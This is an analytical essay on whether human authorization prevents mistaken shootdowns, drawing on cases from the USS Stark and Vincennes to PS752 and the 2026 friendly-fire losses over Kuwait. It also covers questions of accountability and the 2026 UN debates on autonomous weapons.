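On 14 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz in the Persian Gulf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned toward the ship, and the crew did not fire. The crew did nearly everything right, but few people might have heard about it if another Mirage had not attacked the USS Stark three days later.

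Later that month Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a light aircraft from Helsinki to the middle of Moscow. By Russian accounts, Soviet air defenses tracked him several times, and fighter pilots did not receive permission to shoot him down. The approval rule protected him, but he also benefited from Soviet personnel repeatedly mistaking his plane for a friendly one. Anyone counting refusals would have to decide whether to include a correct result that came partly from a mistake.

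Near misses can also be missing from the public record. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane. Britain's defense secretary told Parliament that the encounter was "potentially dangerous", but a leaked American document later called it a "near-shootdown". According to two U.S. defense officials cited in Deccan Herald's *Russian jet nearly shot down UK spy plane due to miscommunication*, the pilot misunderstood a radar operator on the ground, thought he had permission to fire and fired at the plane, but the missile did not launch properly. The plane survived because of that malfunction, not because anyone refused to fire. Without these disclosures, an outsider could easily have thought the pilot had held back.

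The same uncertainty affects the airliners that left Tehran safely before PS752, since it is unclear whether anyone decided to spare them.

### The Stark and the price of holding fire

The USS Stark is the standard example of what can happen when a crew does not shoot. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage hit the frigate with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, in the version released by the U.S. Navy (2018), found that the ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

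The crew had good information. The combat information center tracked the Mirage continuously. The tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, knew that it could carry Exocets with a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, but he expected it to fly past harmlessly. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a radar operator asked at 9:03 p.m. for permission to send the standard warning, and Moncrief answered, "No, wait." The attack was over six minutes later.

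| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and the watch misses the turn |
| 9:07 | The pilot fires the first Exocet from 22.5 nautical miles |
| 9:08 | The Stark sends its first radio warning |
| 9:09 | The first missile hits |

Moncrief had grounds for his expectation. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 similar Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, which struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Including the attack on the Stark, one mission in 331, or about 0.3%, attacked a U.S. warship. Many of these flights would never have come near an American ship, but a captain who fired on every Mirage that did would have shot down many pilots who did not intend to attack his ship.

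The attack on the Stark is less clear evidence of the drawbacks of authorization than people often assume, because nobody asked for approval to fire and was refused. In Sharp's view, the rules of engagement already allowed the ship to defend itself. The watch had not recognized the threat, and the weapons control officer's position was empty when the attack began. The operator at the main console for detecting enemy radar signals had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. With these problems, the ship could have been hit under almost any approval rule.

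The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself in automatic mode, bears most directly on the question of human control. The crew had left it off until shortly before the first missile hit, when they moved it only to standby. The Naval Institute's account suggests that the gun might have stopped both missiles if someone had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside, though the missiles may have approached along the edge of its blind zone. Waiting for a human decision may therefore have led to 37 deaths, but someone could have switched the gun to automatic well before the attack.

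Afterward the Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer, and both were leaving the service, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The attack also led to the guidance not to wait for an enemy's first shot, which Rogers was operating under 14 months later. This is a practical consequence of the selection problem, because a conspicuous failure to fire pushes a navy toward firing sooner, and there is no list of correctly spared aircraft to offset that pressure.

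### Other shootdowns since 1988

Crews have shot down other airliners and friendly aircraft since the Vincennes fired. The table lists some of the better-known cases, excluding those involving shoulder-fired missiles. The last column shows whether a person decided to fire at something, even if they didn't mean to hit the aircraft that was lost.

| Date | Aircraft and deaths | Weapon | Human decision to fire |
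|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, 78 | Ukrainian S-200 missile, during an exercise | Established for a launch at a practice drone; Ukraine's defense ministry denied in court that it hit the airliner |
| July 2014 | Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, 298 | Buk missile from eastern Ukraine | Established by a Dutch court; Russia denies involvement |
| September 2018 | Russian Il-20 off Syria, 15 | Syrian S-200 missile | Unknown |
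| February 2019 | Indian Air Force Mi-17 helicopter, 7 | Indian surface-to-air missile | Established by an Indian inquiry |
| December 2024 | Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, 38 | Russian air defense missiles | Unknown; Russia says the missiles were meant for drones |
| December 2024 | U.S. Navy F/A-18, none | Missile from the USS Gettysburg | Established |
| March 2026 | Three U.S. F-15Es over Kuwait, none | Disputed | Not officially established |

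Much more is known about some of the established cases than others. The Dutch court concluded that someone had launched the Buk deliberately, but it did not identify the crew, so there is no testimony about what they saw on their screen or whether anyone objected. Investigators in the Gettysburg case could question the captain who decided to fire.

Flight 1812 involved a fourth kind of failure, different from those in the Vincennes, F/A-18 and Tehran cases. According to the usual explanation, the crew fired at a legitimate practice target, and the missile then homed in on an airliner far beyond it. Checking the target again would only have confirmed that it was a drone. To prevent the shootdown, someone would have had to decide not to hold the exercise within missile range of an airway.

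A longer table would show more ways a shootdown can happen, but it would not help estimate *V*, because every row would still be a case in which a person or an automated system fired.

### The losses of 2026

The three F-15Es went down on 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war with Iran. All six airmen ejected safely. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, but did not name the weapon.

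Sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the three US F-15s. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays that report and adds that an Iranian drone had killed six American service members shortly before. But New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame.

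A Kuwaiti fighter is the better-supported explanation for the loss of the three F-15Es. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites separate sources who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and says that surface-based systems were no longer the main suspects. Janes reported that Iranian pilots also claimed a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the F-15s in the confusion after the pilots' own raid, though they had an interest in taking credit for that confusion. All of this evidence comes from anonymous or partisan sources. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the three jets only as destroyed by friendly fire.

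If a pilot launched three missiles, a person almost certainly decided to fire, perhaps three times, and the case has little to do with automated classification. If a Patriot fired, the case could resemble the 2003 shootdown of the Tornado or the F/A-18, or neither, depending on the Patriot's mode and what its crew did. Within days, New Lines Magazine cited the incident as a warning about AI, before anyone had established which weapon was involved.

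An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drones and missiles threatened ships and American forces there. Central Command's preliminary finding was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", though it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). An American official confirmed that U.S. forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The investigation is still open. Because another aircraft was responsible, the case does not belong in a count of cases involving ground and ship crews.

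The Pentagon's chief spokesman announced two days later that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", Toropin writes. Researchers counting such incidents across several decades will now have to search for both terms.

### What a handful of cases can settle

A single case is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen. The Tornado shootdown shows that an operator with the power to refuse will not always catch the software's mistake, and the shootdown of Flight PS752 near Tehran shows that an approval rule does not by itself prevent an unapproved launch. Such cases also show how particular failures happen, and an armed force can look for the same problems without knowing how common they are. For example, before another officer orders launchers readied, it can check whether its officers know what that order will do.

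To learn how often authorization works, someone has to count the refusals. The best way is to add unannounced wrong targets to realistic exercises and record what crews do. A crew would have to refuse at least 29 wrong targets in a row before testers could be 95% confident that it approves fewer than one in ten. The result would apply only to the kinds of wrong target tested. Testers would also have to include real threats, because otherwise a crew could pass by never firing.

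It is even harder to tell whether removing the person would make things worse, because that depends on what the weapon would have done alone with the same tracks. The F/A-18 case comes closest to showing this, since on Hawley's account the Patriot fired automatically at a missile that did not exist. If so, removing human approval does not remove the danger. But the Patriots also stopped real ballistic missiles in that war, and we cannot tell from one false launch whether waiting for approval each time would have saved more people than it killed.

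Some of the missing evidence may already exist. The Vincennes's computers recorded tracks and button presses throughout the encounter, and the recording did not depend on a missile launch. If navies have kept similar recordings from uneventful patrols, researchers could look for aircraft that a crew labeled hostile, warned and then let go. They would still have to work out which of those aircraft anyone had seriously considered shooting down.

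## Did human authorization settle who was responsible?

Human authorization did not settle who should answer for the shootdowns. Investigators traced each launch to particular people, but the consequences for those people ranged from none to a long prison sentence and had little to do with how fully they had approved the shot.

Responsibility matters because authorization might also protect aircraft indirectly. A captain who knows he will have to explain a launch may check an altitude he would otherwise have accepted. Mistaken shots would then be rarer even if officers almost never refused a request to fire. But that depends on officers expecting to answer for a wrong shot, and the aftermath of these cases gave them reasons both to expect it and to doubt it.

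### From no discipline to ten years in prison

After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, General Crist gave one officer a letter of censure. Admiral Crowe objected in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He did not think the officer was culpable. He also wrote that such a letter is meant to be a private lesson that does not affect an officer's career, which was hardly possible after so much publicity. Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn the next day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, no one in the Navy would face discipline, and President Reagan agreed with the findings.

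Crowe excused Rogers for relying on wrong information because a captain in combat has to trust his team and can't double-check every report. Crowe and Carlucci excused the team members who gave him that information because of the stress and confusion of the battle. Each excuse is plausible, but together they left nobody at fault.

The outcomes of the two Patriot cases were almost the reverse of what the officers' intentions would suggest. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, whose lieutenant had most likely approved the launch knowingly. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missiles, even though the director had not meant to fire. Hawley thought a reprimand unwarranted because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged it. It is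 unclear whether the Army issued the reprimand.

The board could reply that the lieutenant had followed her rules, while the director had missed evidence of a mistake. On that reasoning, it was blaming him for supervising the system poorly, not for authorizing a shot.

Iran's punishments were much harsher. On 16 April 2023, a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces over PS752, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The commander of the Tor-M1 received 13 years, ten of them enforceable, and the others received one to three years. Iran's accident investigators had blamed the system's operator, but it is unclear whether he was the commander. *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison* reports that *Mizan Online*, the judiciary's website, attributed the commander's action to "ignorance of the situation" and a mistaken belief that the target was hostile.

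Human Rights Watch said the trial had no transparency. The victims' families called it a sham that left senior officials unaccountable, according to PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*. The sentences show that Iran was willing to punish people, but they are poor evidence that it punished those responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the wrong person when an automated system fails. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame despite having had limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A summary by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, points out that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation while the human operator suffers. This can happen by accident or by design.

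The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* describes the common assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. The idea of a moral crumple zone challenges that assurance, which, if false, gives people an unfair reason to blame the human.

The Patriot's tactical director fits the description best, because the board wanted to reprimand him for not stopping missiles he had never meant to launch. But he had some control over both the order and whether to abort. The Army's inquiry also criticized the Army's training, so he was not the only one blamed.

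Elish's term does not fit the Vincennes case well. Rogers had much more control than the tactical director, and his superiors excused both him and his crew. Crowe did not blame Aegis either, writing that it had performed as designed. He held Iran principally responsible because, in his view, it had started the fight with its boats and then let an airliner fly into it. He also criticized the airliner's pilot, who had almost no control over what happened. But the pilot was not operating the system that failed, so applying Elish's term to him would mean broadening it considerably.

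The Tehran case fits only in part because, if Iran's account is right, the operator had a great deal of control. IranWire, citing documents from the military court, reports that Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, had ordered the missile system deployed near the airport to protect the Revolutionary Guard's missile positions. Yet the heaviest sentence went to the commander of a single unit, which is suspicious. If that was unfair, it mainly protected the chain of command, as armies did long before they had automated weapons.

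### Does the prospect of blame make crews careful?

Suppose an officer cared only about his own career. Let *W* be his penalty for shooting at the wrong aircraft, *L* his penalty for letting a real attack through, and *p* the probability that the track is a real attack. Holding fire then costs him *pL* on average, and firing costs him (1 − *p*)*W*. He does better by firing whenever

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

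If the penalties for a wrong shot and a missed attack are equal, he fires once an attack is more likely than not. If the penalty for a wrong shot is a quarter of the penalty for a missed attack, he fires when the chance of an attack is above 20%. If a wrong shot brings no penalty, he fires however small the chance of an attack.

The Navy's treatment of its officers in the Gulf was close to the last of these. The Stark's failure to defend itself had ended two officers' careers, but the Navy disciplined nobody over the Vincennes. The two cases differed, and real officers care about more than their careers, as Rogers's delay in firing suggests. But penalties like these give a captain little career reason to wait, and they could even make authorization less protective.

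Harsher penalties for wrong shots would instead make operators more reluctant to fire, but would also lead to more missed attacks. They would do little to prevent shots by people who wrongly believe they are under attack, because someone who expects a missile to hit him within a minute is unlikely to be thinking about a trial three years later. Rogers and the lieutenant in Kuwait held that belief, and the Tor-M1 operator apparently did too.

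Punishment is more likely to prevent conduct that a person can recognize as wrong at the time. The Tor-M1 operator could not easily tell that his display was pointing the wrong way, but he presumably knew he had no permission to fire. Prison sentences might make the next operator more likely to wait for permission when the radio fails.

### The case for having someone to question

A named decision-maker could be worth having even if that person did nothing that deserves punishment. Investigators have someone to question, victims can ask why he acted as he did, and commanders can't easily dismiss the launch as a technical fault.

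The Vincennes inquiry supports part of this argument, because investigators could not tell from the ship's tapes why Rogers had believed the airliner was descending, and the crew's testimony helped explain it. Crowe found nobody culpable but recommended that a supervising officer confirm or correct important reports, particularly those that arrive as the captain is about to fire. Carlucci said the Navy would also give Aegis operators psychological tests.

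However, investigators can learn from a decision-maker only if they can question him. The Canadian team could not ask the Tor-M1 operator why he had fired without approval. The families responded by campaigning to change how countries investigate such cases. According to PS752 Justice, ICAO's governing council has since adopted an amendment on conflicts of interest in accident investigations, which takes effect in November 2028.

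The argument is weaker for compensation, which usually depends more on whose weapon it was than on who fired it. Within weeks of the Vincennes shootdown, the United States had told Iran that it would offer money to the victims' families. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid without accepting legal liability. It could have done the same if the missiles had launched by themselves. An Ontario court awarded C$107 million, plus interest and costs, to relatives of people killed on PS752. Iran took no part in the case, so the court issued a default judgment.

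### Which kinds of responsibility need a human decision?

Someone can be at fault even if nobody approved the shot. Whoever left the Tor-M1 misaligned may have been at fault, and so may the officials who knew that the Patriot misclassified aircraft and did not warn its crews. Approving a wrong shot does not prove fault either, because the approver may have had good reasons to believe the target was hostile. When there is an approval to judge, investigators can focus on it and pay less attention to earlier decisions.

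In the everyday military sense, command responsibility means that commanders answer for how they train, equip and position their units, whether or not they approved a particular shot. American commanders chose to leave Patriots in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and Iranian commanders chose to put missile units under an airport's flight paths. They would be responsible for those choices even if every launch had been automatic.

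International criminal law defines responsibility more narrowly. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that he knew, or should have known, his subordinates were committing. An honest mistake is often not a crime, and a machine cannot commit a crime. A human decision to fire therefore matters a good deal, because after a fully automatic launch prosecutors might have no subordinate's crime to connect to the commander. In September 2022 the PS752 families asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, to examine the case. The court has not announced an investigation.

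State responsibility depends least on whether anyone approved the launch. Under a rule that the UN's International Law Commission wrote down in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In its application in the International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran repeats that its forces fired "without obtaining authorisation" and maintains that it did not breach the treaties the other states rely on. Whether or not Iran is right about the treaties, the launch remains its act under the 2001 rule, even without approval.

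Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran over PS752.

| Forum | Claim against Iran | Status as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, since July 2023 | Iran failed to prevent and properly punish an offense under the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation | Suspended on the merits while the court considers Iran's objections |
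| ICAO Council, since January 2024 | Iran used weapons against a civil aircraft in flight, contrary to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation | Paused while the International Court of Justice considers Iran's appeal |

The four states filed their response to Iran's appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). That was the latest formal step that the families' chronology lists for either case.

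A human decision matters more under the Montreal Convention than under the Chicago Convention, because the Montreal Convention covers people who destroy an aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally". The applicant states can point to an operator who meant to destroy his target, though Iran can reply that he did not know it was an airliner. If a missile had launched automatically, the applicants would struggle to name anyone who had committed the offense. The Chicago Convention's rule applies to states, so a claim under it does not need an individual offender.

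Responsibility has also become an obstacle to negotiation. The four states want a full account of the shootdown, a public apology and transparent prosecutions as well as compensation. Iran told the ICAO Council that they had refused to negotiate unless it first admitted breaking the law. The council rejected Iran's objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions, and found that further talks had offered no reasonable prospect of success. Brazil dissented, arguing that demanding an admission of responsibility before talks did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation. The United States and Iran had avoided this problem in 1996 by leaving liability unresolved. The families of Flight 655's victims received money, but no court ruled on whether the United States had broken the law.

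## What have the cases been taken to show about rules for autonomous weapons?

People have used these shootdowns to argue for legal standards on the quality of human control, better-trained crews, relying less on human approval, or requiring it. They mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how often a person would catch a machine's mistake, whether anyone could do so in the time available, and whether a human decision to kill matters even when it makes the weapon no more accurate.

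### Has human control become nominal?

Bode and Watts call human control over air defense "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators can't deliberate about a target, because the systems are too fast and the tasks too complex. Second, operators have less to decide each time engineers automate a function, so "control" has come to mean less over the decades. The operators' remaining role is both minimal and "impossibly complex".

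Their evidence comes from a catalogue of automated and autonomous features in 28 air defense systems, compiled from open sources, and from a closer study of five shootdowns: the four from 1988, 2003 and 2020, and that of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. They call a function automated if it runs through a fixed sequence of steps, and autonomous if it chooses between programmed options according to what its sensors detect. Neither kind has to be sophisticated, and a robot vacuum cleaner counts as autonomous in this sense.

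Bode and Watts use the catalogue to argue that militaries have created a norm without announcing it, because decades of operating these systems have made a reduced human role seem normal and appropriate. A treaty requiring "meaningful human control" might then change little, because a state could say that its existing practice already complies.

They therefore want the law to forbid any weapon unless its operators can understand the system, follow the situation and question the machine's choice of target. They also give more weight to control at the moment of use than to decisions made during research and development. Air defense systems already operate within tight technical limits and in controlled environments, so if their operators still lack real control, these limits are not enough to ensure it.

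The F/A-18 shootdown fits their account well, since a Patriot officer had only a small remaining role, which included giving an order whose effect he did not understand. The Vincennes case fits badly, because sailors set the IFF range gate by hand and identified the aircraft themselves, and their captain had minutes to decide. Near Tehran, the Tor-M1 operator also classified the target himself. The Vincennes crew and the Tor-M1 operator still had a great deal to do, and they made mistakes in some of it.

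The catalogue is good evidence of how much engineers have automated, but not of how people use the control they have left, so it can't show how common nominal control is. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they had less information about the operators in most catalogue entries than about those in the shootdowns.

Human control has not declined steadily. After 2003 the Army gave Patriot operators the Weapon Safe control, and the Air Force took over decisions to fire. Bode and Watts accept that militaries have made tactical changes, but object that these changes did not lead anyone to reconsider whether adding more automation was desirable.

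### Automation with a trained crew

Hawley and Scharre draw a less sweeping conclusion. They think a defense against ballistic missiles has to be highly automated, and that an armed force can use it responsibly if its crews understand it. To do this, the force has to find out how the system fails, tell the operators, give them years to become experts, and choose the most cautious setting the threat allows. Scharre's model is the Aegis captain who decides in advance how the ship should respond to each kind of threat. On this view, a person need not approve every missile launch, but someone competent must have decided what the system may do.

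This conclusion explains the two Patriot cases better than any of the others, because the lieutenant in Kuwait did not know how the system failed and the tactical director misunderstood its settings.

Its weakness is that it relies on armed forces to do what they have repeatedly failed to do. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks, yet no one had warned the sailors on watch. A government can also easily claim that its crew was trained, which outsiders would find hard to check. After any shootdown, investigators can conclude that the training was inadequate, and Hawley is unsure what adequate training would be. To make the rule usable, a force would have to set a standard before deployment, such as the share of false tracks a crew must decline to fire on in an exercise, and bar crews that fail to meet it from operating the system.

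### Can a person make the weapon worse?

Davidovic argues that if a weapon works better without a person in the loop, it is very hard to justify keeping one there for safety. One of her examples is CODE, an American program for groups of drones supervised by one operator, who marks the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. Supporters of human control see those three decisions as a model. Davidovic points out that hundreds of drones may be sharing information and changing their behavior faster than the operator can follow.

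She worries that "pretend human control" distracts people from other remedies, including not using AI for some purposes. The cases support this. The Army counted on Patriot operators to compensate for the software's errors and never tested whether they could. Iran had a rule requiring approval, and it kept the airport open during a missile alert.

The cases do not show that a weapon would have done better alone, and the automatic launch Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case is evidence against that claim.

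Davidovic also sees no significant moral difference between approving one target and defining what a weapon may attack within a box drawn on a map, provided the information is equally good. Leaving the Patriots in automatic mode against ballistic missiles was much like drawing such a box. "Ballistic missile" was a sensible target description, but the track that matched it on 2 April 2003 was false.

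Someone who approves a target description in advance relies on the machine to match it correctly later, while someone who approves a particular track can at least look at that track first. The two decisions are equally safe only if the machine's matching is as good as the person's check. Davidovic would probably accept this, because she thinks any moral difference depends on which arrangement works better.

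### A fallible check is still a check

Defenders of mandatory human approval think the shootdowns are reasons to strengthen it. Bode and Watts quote the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called machines that kill without human supervision "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". At a September 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

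The practical argument for human approval is that even an operator who refuses only three of ten wrong shots saves three aircraft. Approval can also stop a mistake from repeating, because a faulty program will fire at every track that meets its criteria, while a person may notice after the first launch that something is wrong.

Admiral Woodward's last-minute decision to spare a Brazilian airliner in 1982 shows that requiring human authorization can work. The shootdown of Flight PS752 supports strengthening that requirement, since the operator was physically able to fire without authorization. There is less support for the hope that people will stop after one mistake. The operator who shot down PS752 fired a second missile at it, and the captain of the Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets within about a minute.

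A weak human check can also do harm if it leads others to accept a less reliable machine. Suppose an army would accept a fully automatic system only if it wrongly targeted no more than two friendly aircraft in 10,000, but would accept ten with an operator there to catch mistakes. If the operator catches nine of the ten, one aircraft is lost. If he catches only three, seven are lost, which is worse than using the better machine with no operator. The Patriot's history looks more like the second outcome. Defenders of human authorization can answer that the machine should have to meet the stricter standard whether or not a person approves its shots, and the cases give good reason to require this.

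### What the disagreement turns on

A human check works best when people and machines make different mistakes. If a machine misidentified 200 of 10,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, an operator with separate evidence who erred 5% of the time would approve ten of those 200 shots. An operator who saw only the machine's symbol and believed it 80% of the time would approve 160.

The lieutenant in Kuwait was closer to the second operator. On the Vincennes, the computers held evidence that contradicted the sailors' mistake, but nobody used it effectively. Whether errors are independent therefore depends on how an armed force arranges its information, not simply on whether a person is in the loop.

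The dispute about speed is harder to resolve. Bode and Watts's conditions seem to rule out automatic fire even against a large missile salvo, and Hawley's case for automation is stronger in that situation. But Rogers and the lieutenant each had some time to think. A rule could require more scrutiny for slower targets without forbidding automatic defense against the fastest ones.

Some people also think a human should decide to kill even if a machine would be just as accurate, because leaving the decision to a machine offends the victim's dignity. No accident record can prove or disprove this, but the cases show that a person can approve a shot without weighing the taking of a life. If dignity requires that weighing, human approval alone is not enough. Rogers believed he was firing at a fighter with people aboard, but the lieutenant, the tactical director and apparently the Tor-M1 operator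 all thought the target was a missile. The lieutenant approved the shot that killed two airmen without ever deciding to kill anyone.

### From incoming missiles to lists of targets

Some AI systems recommend targets on the ground and leave the decision to attack to a person. In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

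Air defense resembles this kind of work in some respects and differs in others.

| | Air defense | AI-recommended ground targets |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes | Often hours or days |
| Risk to the approver from waiting | Often high | Usually low |
| Number of targets | Usually a few at once | Possibly thousands |
| Visibility of a wrong attack | High for an airliner or a friendly jet | Often low |
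| Ways to check | Flight path, IFF, radio calls | Images, intercepted messages, other records |

The lieutenant thought that waiting might get her soldiers killed. An officer reviewing a list of names in an office rarely has that reason to hurry, so the argument from speed is much weaker, except where troops are under fire or a target is about to move.

The pressure comes instead from the number of names to review. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, 20 officers would need about eight weeks of full-time work. A military could choose to provide those officers, but adding staff would not give an air defense crew more time before a ballistic missile arrives.

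Errors are also harder to notice. After a crew destroys an airliner, there is wreckage and a passenger list, and other governments demand an explanation. But if a strike kills someone whom a program wrongly labeled a militant, the attacker may record the death as that of a militant. Officers who never learn about their mistakes are unlikely to discover what the program gets wrong.

The most promising difference is that an analyst may be able to check a recommendation by consulting photographs, messages and colleagues, while the lieutenant had a symbol on a screen. But if the program built its recommendation from the same messages the analyst rereads, their agreement is weak evidence, as it was when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. Analysts also need independent information, but they usually have more time than air defense crews, which makes a hurried approval harder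 to defend.

### What governments have agreed to say

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, but it calls for controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". Such controls might have helped the tactical director.

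The latest UN text is a report by a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told the review conference's preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The second requirement is close to what Hawley, Scharre, and Bode and Watts all want, because a crew that does not know how its system fails cannot anticipate its effects.

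The phrase "control and human judgment" was a compromise. According to one United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the draft's provision for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human could assess whether an attack was legal. According to WILPF, a women's peace organization, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted rules that protected the quality of human decisions as well as ensuring that humans made them.

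Governments already read the phrase differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the report's adoption that the phrase does not require constant direct human control at every stage of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate said human control was important but that states should choose its form. Under that reading, a government could decide for itself that an operator with a few seconds to judge a symbol on a screen provided enough control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

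The text is not a treaty, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient basis for negotiating one. The review conference in November did not agree to start. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American opposition also helped weaken the outcome, which leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

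### Should a definition exclude weapons that a human approves?

The UN report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

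The word "capable" matters a great deal for air defense. The group's chair stated on the record that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair added that a weapon is not excluded just because people chose the class of targets, if the system itself picks the objects within that class. On this reading, a Patriot with an automatic mode would seem to be covered even when its crew has set it to wait for approval, while a weapon that can never fire without an operator's approval would not be.

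A program that only recommends targets to an officer would normally fall outside the definition too, though the boundary is unclear. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while the final text requires only that the parts operate together. Sari thinks the final wording could cover sensors and analysis software merely because they can feed a network that includes an autonomous weapon. The same recommendation program might then be covered in one network but excluded in another where a person must approve every strike. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had called the July draft's definition workable and warned states not to narrow it.

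A narrower definition of autonomous weapons might exclude any system in which a human approves the attack. The shootdowns are a strong argument against using such a definition to decide where standards for human judgment apply. Of the 469 people killed on Iran Air 655, the Tornado, the F/A-18 and PS752, all but one died after a person had decided to fire. The lieutenant who approved the attack on the Tornado had almost no independent way to check the target, yet her approval would have put the case outside the rules. Manufacturers could also avoid the rules by adding a button for a human to approve each attack.

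Even the F/A-18 case would be open to argument. The missiles launched because an officer gave an order, so a government could say that a human had intervened, even though he had not approved an attack. A definition that depends on human intervention needs to say that the person must knowingly decide to engage, and the UN formula does not explicitly say this.

Governments have used definitions to keep weapons out of the debate before. Bode and Watts describe British military doctrine that reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard critics called unrealistic. A House of Lords committee urged the government to align its definition with those of other countries.

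The definition can reasonably be kept narrow, because almost every modern weapon uses a computer somewhere and states are unlikely to accept a treaty that restricts all of them. The law of armed conflict also applies to weapons outside the definition. But a treaty could limit its prohibitions to weapons that fire without approval and still require that anyone who approves a machine's target has the information, time and training to refuse it. The American directive applies its requirement for "appropriate" human judgment to both kinds of weapon. It does not define "appropriate", so it is unclear whether the minute the lieutenant had to judge a missile symbol would have been enough.
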